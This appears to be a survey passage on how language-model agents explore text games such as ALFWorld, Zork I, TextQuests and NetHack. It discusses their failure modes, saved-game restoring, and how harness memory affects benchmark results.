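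In TALES, Cui and colleagues saw that the most successful agents worked out which place to visit first and which objects the task required. Weaker agents spent their turns on distractors, which are objects and containers unrelated to the goal. ALFWorld's rooms contain so many distractors that an agent that tries them all runs out of turns.

Common sense doesn't help an agent with game rules that differ from real life, such as ALFWorld's limit of carrying one object at a time. ALFWorld has only one error message, "Nothing happens". According to Cui and colleagues, the most common failure arising from this message began when an agent picked up an object loosely related to its task. The agent then found the object it needed and tried to take it, but when it read "Nothing happens", it didn't realise that it had to put the first object down.

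The message could mean that the command is worded wrongly, that the object is out of reach, or that the agent's hands are full. An agent that thought of the third possibility could test it with two commands, by putting down what it holds and trying again. The agents that failed had enough commands to run this test, but they had no reason to suspect the rule, because it contradicted everything they knew about households. The strongest models of 2026 get past this obstacle, either because they have become better at such experiments or because they have read about the rule.

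The early TALES models had similar trouble in Zork I. Some did not realize they needed a light for the dark area, and some spent many turns on a closed door although they had already found another way to the place behind it.

### Repeating what failed

In ScienceWorld, some of the weaker models tested in TALES looped through the same few actions, and a few restarted the game repeatedly. In Zork I, even many of the stronger models kept repeating failed commands or circling through the same rooms. Cui and colleagues were surprised by this because they strongly suspected that the models had been trained on records of Zork being played.

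An agent that reacts only to the current text cannot escape a loop, but an LLM agent has the whole transcript in its input. When it returns to a room, it can see what happened last time, so it always has the information it needs to try something else. A plausible reason that LLM agents still get stuck is that language models tend to continue patterns, and a transcript in which the player has tried the same door four times is a strong pattern. Phan and colleagues observed that models repeated old actions more often as the history grew, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

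Software around the model can break loops of repeated commands. Lima's winning agent in the 2019 cooking competition did this by counting its past commands, which is much like applying a novelty bonus during play. But banning all repetition would hurt performance. Attacks on Zork's troll succeed partly by chance, so attacking again after a miss is good play. A player may also have to return to a room several times to check whether a mechanism elsewhere has changed it.

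### A language model chooses the saved game

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) combines the two approaches. It still archives states and returns to them, but a language model, GPT-4, replaces the hand-written rules. GPT-4 picks the state to return to, chooses the actions to try from there, and judges whether a newly discovered state is interesting enough to store. In the example of Zork's living room, the model could use general knowledge of what lanterns are for to keep the visit with the lantern and ignore a hundred inventories that differ only by a leaflet.

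On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, the method solved every problem, and did so 70.8% faster than the best conventional search. It also succeeded in TextWorld games where a Reflexion agent, which writes comments on its failed attempts, failed completely. Like the original, the method depends on being able to return the game to any earlier state, which many real tasks don't allow. Cui and colleagues list its evaluation among those that give the agent important facts about the environment that it would otherwise have to discover. The results are therefore better evidence about searching a familiar kind of environment than about working out the rules of an unfamiliar one.

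TextQuests leaves the same choice to the model, without an archive or a separate search program. One line of the prompt explains that the model can type "restore" and a step number to return to that step. The model has to notice that something has gone wrong and decide how far back the mistake was. An example from Phan and colleagues shows models using this to try different approaches to the same puzzle. A risky attempt that the model later undoes can't lower its result, because each game is scored by the furthest point the model reached at any time.

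The advantage of having saved games grew over the course of a run, and it was larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, at over 10%, than for Grok 3 mini, at 6%. A weak model probably gains less because it doesn't recognise when it is in a dead state. Three models are too few to estimate how much the gain increases with model strength. Saved games also can't help when a model never thinks of trying a useful command.

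### Looking for information or following habits

An agent can explore a kitchen well just by doing what people usually do there, without looking for information. Testing whether a model deliberately seeks information requires a world where such habits are useless or wrong. James's rotating room is a small test of this kind, and most models before Claude Opus 5 failed it because they expected the crank to affect something nearby.

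ARC-AGI-3 is a much larger test of exploration, though not a text game. Its small abstract games on a coloured grid come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. An agent that tried things at random or held on to a wrong first guess would waste many actions, so this is good evidence that the model experimented purposefully. The model turned what it observed into logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

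GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on what it could carry from one turn to the next. With the standard harness, which passes on only the notes that the model chooses to keep, it scored 62.7% and cost $26,000 to run. With a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. One likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning easily loses track of its hypotheses and of why it was running an experiment. Text-game harnesses that delete the model's reasoning after every command, as the one in TALES does for some models, may make a model look less curious than it is for the same reason.

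Nobody has published a comparable result for a long text game with unfamiliar rules. GPT-6 Astra's 66.9% on the Jericho games comes partly from knowing published solutions, and its remaining failures are concentrated in certain games. This pattern is equally consistent with a model that explores well but misses some obscure puzzles and with one that relies on recall and does badly where it remembers little. Scores can't distinguish the two, so a researcher would have to check whether each command was likely to give the agent new information.

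### Winning NetHack

NetHack combines most of these difficulties. The dungeon is different in every game, death is final, and a win takes tens of thousands of turns. The game also gives the player very little information. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes reading the source code to learn how to win as practically a rite of passage for enthusiasts.

GPT-6 Astra did the same. According to Kenny, it won on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns, with a dwarven Valkyrie. It stored what it needed in files instead of relying on one enormous conversation, and wrote helper programs for the tedious parts of play. Kenny, who had spent months trying to build the perfect interface by hand, wrote none of the code for the winning one.

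The dungeon is random, so a memorised walkthrough would not work, and the win is strong evidence of planning and careful play over a very long game. It is weaker evidence of discovery, because almost any rule that a player would otherwise have to learn by experiment can be found in the source code.

Ryan and colleagues, of the software-testing company Antithesis, are less impressed. They describe the wins by AI models and hand-written bots as narrow escapes that needed lucky dungeons and a beginner-friendly character, and the Valkyrie is indeed one of the easier ones. The company's own product searches the game's possible courses for one that ends in victory. It finds one within five minutes for nearly 80% of randomly generated dungeons, with a median of under two minutes for those. As in Go-Explore, a death ends only one line of the search. GPT-6 Astra had to start over in a new dungeon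 each time it died, so its one win in three attempts is not comparable to the company's 80%.
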